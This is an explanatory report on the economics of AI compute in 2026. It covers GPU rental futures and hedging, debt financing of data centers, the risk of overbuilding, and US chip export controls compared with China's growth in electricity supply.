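When rents fall to $2.40, the startup loses money on the futures but saves the same amount on rent. However, exchanges require traders to deposit money and cover losses daily, so the startup might have to find much of the $365,000 before the cheaper month begins. A company between funding rounds could run out of cash even though its hedge was working.

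The hedge also pays out in money rather than GPUs, so in a shortage like that of spring 2026, a startup could collect $438,000 and still have nowhere to run its models. Architect has tried to solve this problem with a network called ComputeConnect, which would let traders exchange a futures position for GPU capacity, as Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* describes. The network would work only if some providers had kept capacity free for these exchanges.

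### How futures could increase supply

Futures could make risky projects worth building. Suppose a neocloud can open a cluster of 1,000 B200s next year and needs $4 an hour per chip to repay its loans. It expects to rent the chips for $6, but at $3 it would go bankrupt. By selling futures at $5.50, it would give up 50 cents of expected rent but avoid most of the risk of bankruptcy. Lenders would then have more reason to finance the cluster, perhaps at a lower interest rate.

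When CME announced its plans, Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, said that being unable to hedge had held back spending on data centers. DRW backs Silicon Data, so Wilson has a stake in compute trading. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year without futures, so a lack of hedging can't have held it back very much overall. The largest projects can already use long contracts instead. IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft fixes the rent for much longer than CME's futures could, and Microsoft gets actual GPUs. Futures would be more useful to a neocloud whose customers sign for a few months at a time.

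Chipmakers might benefit from forward prices even if they never traded futures themselves. Futures traders lose money if they overestimate rents, so a memory maker could trust a high futures price for 2029 more than its customers' forecasts, which may be inflated. But GPU rents are only loosely connected to memory prices. For instance, rents could stay high because data centers were scarce, while memory makers had more than they could sell.

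CME's contracts also end too soon for most factories. If the first one covers October 2026, the last covers September 2029, just as SK Hynix's Indiana plant would start volume production. A data center that takes a year to build could still lock in rents for about two years of its life. Futures trading usually concentrates on the nearest months, though, so even the listed contracts for 2029 might have few buyers.

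Another argument is that selling forward gives competing producers more reason to expand. In the earlier example, two memory makers each sold 50 units at $10. If one added 5 units, the price fell to $9 and its revenue fell from $500 to $495. Suppose that this company had already sold 40 of its units forward at $10. It would earn $400 on those and $135 on the other 15, for a total of $535. Expanding now raises its revenue because the lower price applies only to the 15 units it had not already sold.

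Allaz and Vila (1993) worked out this effect in *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency*. In their simplest model, two rival producers increase their combined output by 20% once they can sell forward. GPU owners could also increase output if they were holding back capacity to keep rents up. They had almost no spare capacity in early 2026, so the effect would matter more in a weaker market. It would also give Nvidia little reason to expand, because Nvidia mainly sells chips rather than GPU-hours.

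All of these arguments depend on having enough traders on both sides. To hedge two years of rent, the neocloud with 1,000 B200s would have to sell 24,000 contracts, and someone would have to buy them. AI developers are natural buyers because they lose when rents rise. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market* reports that large commodity brokers are preparing to offer compute derivatives, which could bring in speculators to buy the contracts when developers don't.

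### GPU time cannot be stored

Futures prices work differently for compute than for a storable good like wheat, because an unused GPU-hour can't be saved and sold later.

For wheat, storage ties the futures price to the current one. If wheat costs $5 a bushel and it costs 50 cents to finance and store it for six months, the six-month futures price can't rise far above $5.50. Traders would otherwise buy wheat, store it and sell futures for a safe profit. Nobody can make this trade with GPU time, so the futures price depends only on expectations and on how much traders charge for taking risk:

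futures price = expected rent on that date + risk premium

The risk premium can be negative, as it was for the neocloud that accepted $5.50 when it expected $6. Because GPU-hours can't be stored, GPU futures could trade at $3 for June and $10 for December without anyone being able to profit by saving June's GPU-hours for December. It also means there are no stocks to release when a shortage arrives, so rents can jump.

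But users can sometimes move their demand to another month. If a lab sees those two prices and can run its experiments in June, it saves $7 on every GPU-hour and leaves December's chips for someone who can't wait. A visible forward price could therefore help even without any new chips. However, labs racing to release a model will often refuse to wait six months, and a company that answers customers' questions can't answer them in advance.

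### Old chips and mismatched indexes

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) points out that a new generation of GPUs arrives every 18 to 24 months, so the chip behind a one-year contract may be out of date by the time the contract ends. CME's furthest contracts would last for one or two generations. An owner of B200s could still want B200 futures to hedge against a sudden fall in rents when a better chip appears. Hedging would be harder for a builder ordering Rubin chips for 2027, because CME has announced no Rubin contract, and B200 futures would be a poor substitute if Rubin's arrival pushed B200 rents down while Rubin rents stayed high.

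Contracts could instead follow the price of inference tokens. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, which supports perpetual futures, proposed this to the CFTC alongside contracts on GPU rents. A token contract would not become obsolete when a particular chip does, and it would suit a company that pays to use models rather than renting GPUs. But a token from a small model is worth much less than one from the best model, and the best model changes every few months.

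Another problem, shown in the last two rows of the hedging table, is basis risk, the danger that a hedger's own price will move differently from the index. When the index fell to $2.40 but the startup's rent stayed at $2.90, the startup paid $3.40 an hour, more than if it had not hedged. Such gaps are common. At one point in May 2026, Ornn's H100 index was more than 50 cents above Silicon Data's, almost as much as the price rise in the example. Because posted prices are slow to rise in a shortage, a contract that follows them might also pay nothing when a hedger most needs the money.

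Identical chips can do different amounts of work, depending on the network, memory and software around them. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a common unit as a technical requirement for trading compute. Some Chinese data centers already bill customers in a unit called "one degree of compute", equal to 312 trillion operations a second for one hour. A unit based on operations is easy to define, but it would not reflect differences in memory and networking.

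### A few firms on both sides

Suppose that a cloud company's posted price makes up 20% of an index, and that the company has bought 10,000 futures contracts. It raises its posted price by 50 cents, which lifts the index by 10 cents:

10,000 contracts × 730 hours × $0.10 = $730,000

If few customers pay the posted price, raising it costs the company almost nothing. The CFTC asks how exchanges could prevent this and stop a provider from moving deals onto or off the marketplaces an index uses. An index of completed deals would make manipulation more expensive, because the company would have to rent GPUs at the false price. But a large provider could still make a few deals at that price with a friendly customer.

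The firms that produce the indexes have ties to the market too. DRW backs Silicon Data and also trades commodities, and Compute Desk's investors include Anthropic and finance chiefs of hyperscalers. These ties give the CFTC good reason to ask who controls the indexes, though they don't mean the firms would distort them. Limits on how many contracts one firm can hold would reduce the profit from manipulation. To set these limits, exchanges need to know how much GPU time is available to rent, and most GPU time is committed under private contracts.

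*AI Token Futures Market* also compares Nvidia's influence over GPUs to OPEC's over oil. Traders have used oil futures for decades despite OPEC, so a dominant producer need not prevent a futures market from working. It makes prices harder to predict, which gives other companies more reason to hedge. But a dominant producer becomes a serious problem if it can trade on its own plans. Nvidia knows when its next chip will ship and how many it will make, which other traders would have to guess.

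### What happened with bandwidth and electricity

Around 2000, several companies tried to turn internet capacity into a traded commodity. Enron announced its first bandwidth trade in December 1999, for a month of capacity between New York and Los Angeles. Bandwidth had many of the features that worry critics of compute futures. Nobody could store it, the technology improved quickly, and established phone companies had little interest in helping a new rival publish their prices. Telecom companies had also laid far more fiber than they needed, and prices collapsed. Trading mostly stopped after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

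Enron's fraud and the glut of fiber make it hard to tell whether bandwidth trading would have failed anyway. The episode is more informative about supply. Telecom companies borrowed heavily and built too much, without a working futures market. If they had seen realistic prices for 2001 and 2002, many would have built less. Compute futures could have the same effect. In late November 2026, a B300 rented for $10.87 an hour. If futures for 2028 had been trading at $4, some builders would have cancelled their projects. That might have saved investors a lot of money, but it would have meant less compute.

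Electricity is a more encouraging example, because companies trade it years ahead even though it is expensive to store. The New York Mercantile Exchange, now part of CME, launched electricity futures in 1996 and withdrew them a few years later when trading dried up, but later contracts did much better. Nodal now offers more than 1,000 contracts covering hundreds of locations, so a power company can usually find one whose price is close to what it pays. Compute exchanges could also reduce basis risk by listing many contracts for different chips and regions, but in a new market this would leave few traders for each contract.

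Forward sales also seem to have made electricity companies compete harder. *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia, 2008) studied the California, New England and PJM markets. Where power producers had already committed to supply customers at fixed prices, they had less reason to hold back output, and wholesale prices were much lower than their market power would otherwise have allowed.

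There is less evidence that forward trading quickly leads to new power plants. Companies trade electricity futures in both PJM and Texas, but Texas has added supply faster, for reasons that have little to do with futures. PJM's plan to offer contracts of up to 15 years also suggests that futures lasting a few years don't give gas plant builders enough certainty.

### Does hedging make companies invest more?

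Companies that hedge may differ from those that don't in many other ways, so comparing the two groups is weak evidence of what hedging does. Two studies avoided this problem by looking at events that changed companies' ability to hedge.

In *Risk Management and Firm Value*, Pérez-González and Yun (2013) studied how the introduction of weather derivatives in 1997 affected energy companies. These contracts pay out when, for example, a winter is unusually warm and households buy less gas. Companies that used them invested more, borrowed more and became more valuable. The contracts helped most at companies whose income had always depended heavily on the weather.

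Gilje and Taillard (2017) studied the reverse in *Does Hedging Affect Firm Value?* Canadian oil producers hedged with futures tied to a benchmark price, but their local prices stopped tracking it closely, so the hedges suddenly protected them less. Compared with similar, unaffected producers, they cut investment, sold assets and lost value.

Together these are the best evidence that compute futures could increase investment. The Canadian case also shows how much the index matters, because companies build less when a poorly matched benchmark makes their hedges unreliable. Compute futures lack one advantage of weather derivatives, which use measurements from weather stations that no trader can influence.

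Neither study shows that total supply would rise in a shortage. An energy company that decided to invest more could buy equipment from suppliers with spare capacity. But if futures had persuaded neoclouds to order 10% more GPUs in 2026, Nvidia could not have made 10% more that year, so the neoclouds would have taken chips from other customers or paid more for them.

### What trading can change within months

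Over a few months, trading can only make better use of chips that already exist. Much of this would come from renting and reselling GPU time, but futures could help by providing a public price. A startup with a spare week on its cluster would know roughly what to charge, and a buyer would know whether the offer was fair. Companies that rent extra GPUs in case rents rise might also rent fewer if they could hedge against the increase. Hedging would not help companies that mainly fear finding no GPUs at all, because a cash-settled contract doesn't guarantee them any.

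Nobody knows how much usable compute trading would free up, but the likely gains are small compared with the growth in supply. The world's AI computing power grew about 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, supply grows by 5% in 19 days and by 20% in 70 days.

| One-time gain from better use of chips | Equivalent growth in supply |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 days |
| 10% | 36 days |
| 20% | 70 days |

Even the 20% gain, which seems optimistic, would therefore bring forward the total supply of compute by little more than two months. It would be worth a lot to the startups and universities that got the extra GPU time, and it would matter more if chip production slowed. But the gain would come only once, because a GPU that is already busy can't be put to use again.

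Safer revenue from futures should matter most over one to three years, when it could help builders finish more data centers, provided they can get chips and power.

Increasing the supply of chips takes longer, and SK Hynix and TSMC had already started expanding before CME's contracts were approved. Futures could influence what they build next, when managers have to judge whether high demand will last into the 2030s. CME's contracts would provide prices only 36 months ahead, so the exchanges would need to list longer contracts and find people willing to trade them.

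## Can the buildout be financed?

A high price for compute brings new supply only if someone pays for chips and data centers long before customers pay to use them. A B300 rented for $10.87 an hour in late November 2026, but a company that started building then would sell its first GPU-hour a year or more later, at a price nobody can know. Its lenders have to guess what chips will earn in 2028 and after. In 2026 lenders provided enormous sums to companies with strong finances or strong customers, but by autumn they had become much more cautious about lending to everyone else.

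### What a gigawatt costs

Most estimates of the cost of one gigawatt of data center capacity fall between $35 billion and $60 billion. The low figure comes from the research firm Bernstein, as reported in Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein put the cost of each rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. In the same proportions, about $20 billion of the $35 billion would go to chips and servers, and $15 billion to infrastructure such as the building, cooling and electrical equipment. Nvidia estimated $50 billion to $60 billion, probably because it assumed more expensive future chips.

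Epoch AI modeled a one-gigawatt site that costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. On its assumptions, electricity makes up only about 7% of that cost.

The largest companies' spending plans for 2026 come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
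| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion |
| Total | Up to $828 billion |

At $50 billion per gigawatt, $828 billion would pay for about 17 GW. The actual capacity is lower because some of the money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. In January, the first four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion in total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by October they expected to spend $720 to $740 billion, and all the signs were that they would spend more in 2027.

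### Where the money comes from

Until recently, these companies could pay for data centers with cash from their other businesses. But the combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft was the only one of the five companies in the table that still had positive free cash flow.

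The largest companies can cover the gap by selling bonds. In early December, Amazon completed a sale of convertible notes that pay 0.75% interest. The rate is low because buyers can exchange the notes for shares.

Neoclouds can't borrow on those terms, so they offer lenders their GPUs and customer contracts as security. Lenders care most about who will pay to rent the GPUs. The rates below come from *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), except for Lambda's, from *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

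| Deal | Interest rate | Main source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda loan, October 2026 | 6.78% | Contracts with two financially strong customers |
| CoreWeave loan, March 2026 | 7% | A contract with Meta |
| SpaceX lease, December 2026 | 8.28% | SpaceX itself |
| CoreWeave loan, August 2026 | 11% | CoreWeave's own guarantee |
| Fermi equipment loans | 12.3–16.9% | Fermi, whose only tenant has signed a non-binding letter |

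CoreWeave borrowed four percentage points more cheaply when lenders could rely on Meta's contract than when they had to rely on CoreWeave.

In a lease, another company buys the chips and the user pays for them over time. A company managed by the investment firm Apollo will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPUs for SpaceX, which pays 15% up front and the rest in 19 quarterly installments. The lease is "hell-or-high-water," so SpaceX must keep paying whatever happens. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) reports that lenders still worried SpaceX might launch the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them. Meta leases whole buildings. It is paying only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029.

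Nvidia also invests in its customers and guarantees their debts. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia's role to a central bank's. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, and OpenAI agreed to use only Nvidia equipment there. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, later said the guarantee applies only once the financing, land, power and chip orders are under way (Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026)). Nvidia has also reached preliminary agreements with six financial firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion over time (Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026)).

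Nvidia risks financing demand for its own chips. *The Machine Must Be Fed* (Anderson, 2026) compares this to the telecom bust around 2000, which left routers unopened in their boxes. Equipment makers had lent customers the money to buy their products, then lost both the sales and the loans when those customers failed. Nvidia is much richer than those companies were, with $64.9 billion of profit in its latest quarter. As long as its chips are sold out, its guarantees affect who gets them more than how many it sells.

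### How long does a chip last?

The rent a builder needs depends heavily on how long its chips will keep earning money. Suppose that each GPU costs $60,000 with its share of the server and network, and $40,000 for its share of the building and power equipment. At about 480,000 chips per gigawatt, that comes to $48 billion. The builder pays 10% a year on its financing, spreads the cost of the building over 15 years, and rents out every chip all the time. The yearly payment on each part is

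payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the rent the builder needs.

| Chip life | Chip and server | Building and power equipment | Electricity, staff and repairs | Rent needed per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.75 | $0.60 | $0.30 | $3.65 |
| 6 years | $1.57 | $0.60 | $0.30 | $2.47 |

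If chips last three years instead of six, the builder needs 48% more rent. Raising the interest rate from 10% to 12% increases the rent needed with six-year chips by only 7%, to $2.64. In Epoch AI's model, which is just as sensitive to chip life, a gigawatt costs $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Alphabet and CoreWeave both assume that their chips last six years when they calculate their profits. CoreWeave switched from five years in 2023, citing better hardware and software. A longer assumed life spreads the cost of a chip over more years, so profits look higher on the same cash spending. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, points out that companies were lengthening these estimates while H100 rents fell by more than half. But H100 rents rose in 2026, when the chip was four years old, which makes six years look more reasonable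 than it did in 2025. A shortage keeps old chips valuable, though, so the 2026 rents are weak evidence of how long chips would earn money in a glut.

Lenders don't rely on the six-year figure. SpaceX's lease and CoreWeave's recent guaranteed loans all have to be repaid in less than five years.

Neoclouds have little room for error. 中财网's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026) summarizes investment research finding that a typical project no longer covers its cost of capital if its GPUs last less than five years or arrive three months late. A 15% fall in rental prices has the same effect on a neocloud that relies on short rentals, and B300 rents fell by more than 15% in the autumn of 2026.

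### Epoch AI's study of Anthropic

The Information, in an undated introduction to a panel of neocloud executives, described capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tested that idea in August by tracing how Anthropic was paying for its data centers. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan. Investors agreed to much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, which makes it a good test of whether they would lend against future growth.

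The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

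The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and get 8.5% interest, while the largest protected group gets 5.75%. Broadcom's promise is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points, because the protected lenders are also first in line for repayment. The study's strongest evidence is probably that some investors accepted the risk of Anthropic failing in return for 8.5% interest.

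Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of computing capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and lease the capacity to Anthropic, with Google covering part of the losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay. Lenders to one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, still charge 7.75% interest, perhaps because construction could run late.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading labs. This assumes that the labs' revenue keeps growing, that their first loans perform well, and that suppliers remain willing to share the risk. The last assumption gets harder to meet as the deals grow. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. If every gigawatt needed the same guarantee, Broadcom would be promising to cover up to $580 billion of losses. Its actual exposure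 would be smaller, because it falls as the labs make their payments, and because later deals may need less support.

Anthropic is also an unusually good borrower. Its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and a company growing more slowly might not have found the same lenders. According to Forkast, Bloomberg reported in August that investors were discussing a second financing package for Anthropic, worth $36 billion, but its terms were still preliminary.

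### Lenders become more cautious

Lenders and investors grew more cautious soon after Epoch AI's study. On October 1, Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported that banks and investors thought Nvidia's chips were worth less as collateral than Nvidia did. According to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), Reuters reported in November that lenders were tightening their terms even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment. A week later, the Financial Times reported that banks were selling debt tied to data centers and chips, a story repeated in Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026).

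A bank may sell loans that it still considers sound. According to Sing Tao Daily's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), ING and Société Générale were looking for buyers for up to $800 million of data center debt. That is a small amount compared with SpaceX's lease. JPMorgan and Citigroup planned to keep their AI loans but pay other investors to take on part of the risk, which would let the banks lend more (EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026)).

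Company filings give firmer evidence about how much of a GPU's cost lenders will fund. When SpaceX's lenders committed to its lease in October, the only payments in their letter were quarterly rent. The final terms, filed on December 4, added the 15% upfront payment, so the lenders now fund 85%. CoreWeave's August loan covers only 70% of the cost of its GPUs, but it predates the November reports, so that month's tightening can't have caused the lower share.

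The share of the cost that lenders cover determines how much a company with limited cash can buy. A neocloud with $3 billion of its own can buy $20 billion of GPUs if lenders cover 85%, but only $10 billion if they cover 70%.

Elon Musk, who competes with the neoclouds, exaggerated when he claimed in October that debt markets had almost completely closed to companies without large revenues outside AI data centers. Lambda closed its loan that same month, although it needed two strong customers to get it. But weaker projects were struggling. ZanKore, an Indonesian company, missed its October target for finding lenders to share a $3.1 billion loan.

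### Is the industry building too much?

Revenue is the best argument that the spending makes sense. OpenAI and Anthropic increased their combined annualized revenue from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026).

Adding 17 GW to the 30 GW of AI data centers that existed at the end of 2025 gives 47 GW, which would cost roughly $400 billion a year to own and run at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt. If the leading labs kept their 2025 share of the world's AI compute, 20 to 30%, they would pay $80 to $120 billion of that, close to what OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning. If chips last only three years, the labs would pay about $120 to $180 billion a year. They have other expenses, but at their recent growth rate they could soon afford either amount.

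That leaves 70 to 80% of the cost for everyone else, and it is harder to tell whether they can pay. Google and Meta use AI in search and advertising, but outsiders can't measure how much revenue it adds. Some startups rented GPUs they turned out not to need.

Critics think a bust has already begun or soon will. The technology writer Ed Zitron makes this case in *The NVIDIA Bubble* (2026), and Minevich declared the AI gold rush over in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (2026). Customers were still renting nearly every available chip for most of 2026, so it is hard to argue that the industry had overbuilt by then. The critics' case is stronger for capacity that will open in 2027 and 2028, because companies had to order it based on demand forecasts.

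Small errors in those forecasts grow quickly. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that slight changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes one or two years later (24/7 Wall St., 2026). A lab that expects demand to grow 10% a month will prepare for almost ten times as much after two years. If demand grows 7% a month instead, the lab will need only about five times as much compute, and about half of what it planned for will be surplus. If it has signed leases for all of that compute, it could go bankrupt even though demand grew fivefold.

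The largest companies have made commitments that would be hard to escape. By the end of September, Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. These commitments make a sudden halt to construction less likely, but they also mean building could continue for some time after demand weakens.

### What a bust would do to compute

If revenue keeps growing, lenders will probably keep funding the strongest companies, and chips and power will limit compute more than money does. AI progress would then continue at roughly the pace that chip production allows, and more of the compute would go to companies that can borrow cheaply.

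If the industry has built too much, rents will fall but most of the chips will keep running. In the example above, a builder needs $2.47 an hour to recover its investment, but only $0.30 to cover electricity, staff and repairs. Once it has bought the chips, it loses less by renting them out at $1 than by switching them off. If it goes bankrupt and a rival buys everything at 40% of the original cost, the new owner can break even at $1.17 an hour. Startups and universities that couldn't afford compute in 2026 could then run far more experiments.

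Some of that capacity might be lost for a while. Under a $5 billion loan made to xAI in 2025, lenders can take over its Colossus cluster and rent it out if xAI defaults. But in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, McNulty (2026) doubts the lenders would know how to run it, because large clusters break down constantly and depend on the people who know them. Feeley expects the powered sites to hold their value better than the GPUs. Companies with cash could buy those sites cheaply and fill them with newer chips.

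Total compute would also keep growing during all but the worst busts. The world's AI computing power grew about 2.6-fold in a year, so chips from the past year make up about 60% of the total. If chip sales only matched the past year's, the total would still grow 1.6-fold in the next year. If sales fell by half, it would grow 1.3-fold. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, effective compute would grow 4.8-fold with flat sales and 3.9-fold with halved sales, compared with 7.8-fold if computing power kept growing at its recent rate.

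The slowdown would get worse later, because memory makers and TSMC would postpone factories that take years to build. When demand recovered, buyers would face another shortage. The leading labs might also suffer sooner than these totals suggest, because they depend on investors as well as customers. A lab that had lost its funding could not take advantage of cheap compute.

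## What happens when governments restrict or expand supply?

Governments sometimes block companies from getting chips or power. American rules keep the best AI chips out of China, but China adds generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States. Comparing the two countries is therefore a rough test of whether chips or power matter more. Within the United States, the federal government is trying to speed up data center construction while some states and towns are trying to stop it.

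### China's power and America's chips

China's generating capacity grew by about 540 GW in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, while American developers added about 53 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Around four fifths of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which usually run well below their maximum output, so the total overstates how much power China gained. But the country's electricity use rose by about 500 terawatt-hours that year, slightly more than all the world's data centers used.

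Epoch AI estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, reports from the same research that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of computing power is smaller because its chips are weaker on average. Chinese officials and engineers sometimes give higher figures for China. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who put China at 21% and the United States at 46%, but those shares are for computing capacity in general.

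Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, owned by Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, they estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale when each building opened.

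| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | About 1.1 million |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,200 |

The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

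Colossus 2 draws 5.6 times as much power as Horinger and gets 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. China could probably supply the extra power, but getting enough chips would be harder. To match Colossus 2's power draw, Horinger would need about 630,000 chips of the kind it uses now, more than 40% of all the comparable chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. It would still have only 40% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Other Chinese sites may grow faster. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says that the AI developer plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips there.

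### How American chip controls work

A company needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, to send advanced AI chips to China. The requirement also covers chips made abroad with American technology. To decide which chips count as advanced, the bureau mainly uses a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

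An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to comply with US export controls. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. After the United States closed that gap a year later, Nvidia offered the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but enough memory bandwidth to run models well. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped sales in April 2025.

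The Trump administration later loosened the controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast, don't, so officials refuse licenses for them by default. The seller must also certify that exports won't delay American orders and that shipments to China won't exceed half the product's American sales.

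Those conditions are meant to address the worry that chips sold to China are chips taken from American customers. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that when chip supply is inelastic, the United States loses more computing power from each exported H200 than China gains. The reason is that memory is scarce, and newer chips do more computing with it. A B300 uses about twice as much memory as an H200 but does 2.5 times as much computing. The memory in 250,000 H200s, the number IFP says Nvidia had made for China, could therefore go into 125,000 B300s with the computing power of about 312,000 H200s. On this calculation, the United States would lose 25% more computing power than China gained. The argument is weaker if the H200s use older memory that wouldn't fit the newer chips, or if memory stops being scarce.

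China's government wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and it has approved imports of Nvidia's H200 only in small numbers. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips the United States had licensed for these companies had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The chips therefore sat unused in one of the few parts of China short of power, although the country as a whole had plenty of electricity.

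Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China. It sold $2.4 billion worth in its third quarter and left them out of its next forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $28,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 86,000 chips, far fewer than the reported stockpile. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sales, or Reuters' two sources may have overstated the number.

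### How Chinese companies get compute anyway

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
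| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models seem to need, gave a similar total. The individual rows are much less certain. News of a single smuggling case raised the median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Renting became the largest source because the controls applied to moving chips, and a chip in Malaysia can serve a customer in Beijing without crossing a border. A few thousand kilometers between a data center and its users matter little for large training runs, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center. ChinaTalk cites the distance as a reason to doubt that Chinese labs can use this capacity for such runs, but, as one reader replied, Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

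In November 2026 the United States moved to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since November 19, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million:

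12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s

That is less than 1% of Horinger's computing capacity. Data centers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license for existing customers. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

The rule followed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore and Malaysia have both looked into the shipments, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If the rule works, rented compute could shrink quickly, because a data center can switch off a customer much more easily than a government can recover smuggled chips. But customers could hide their ownership or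 split their work among many small providers.

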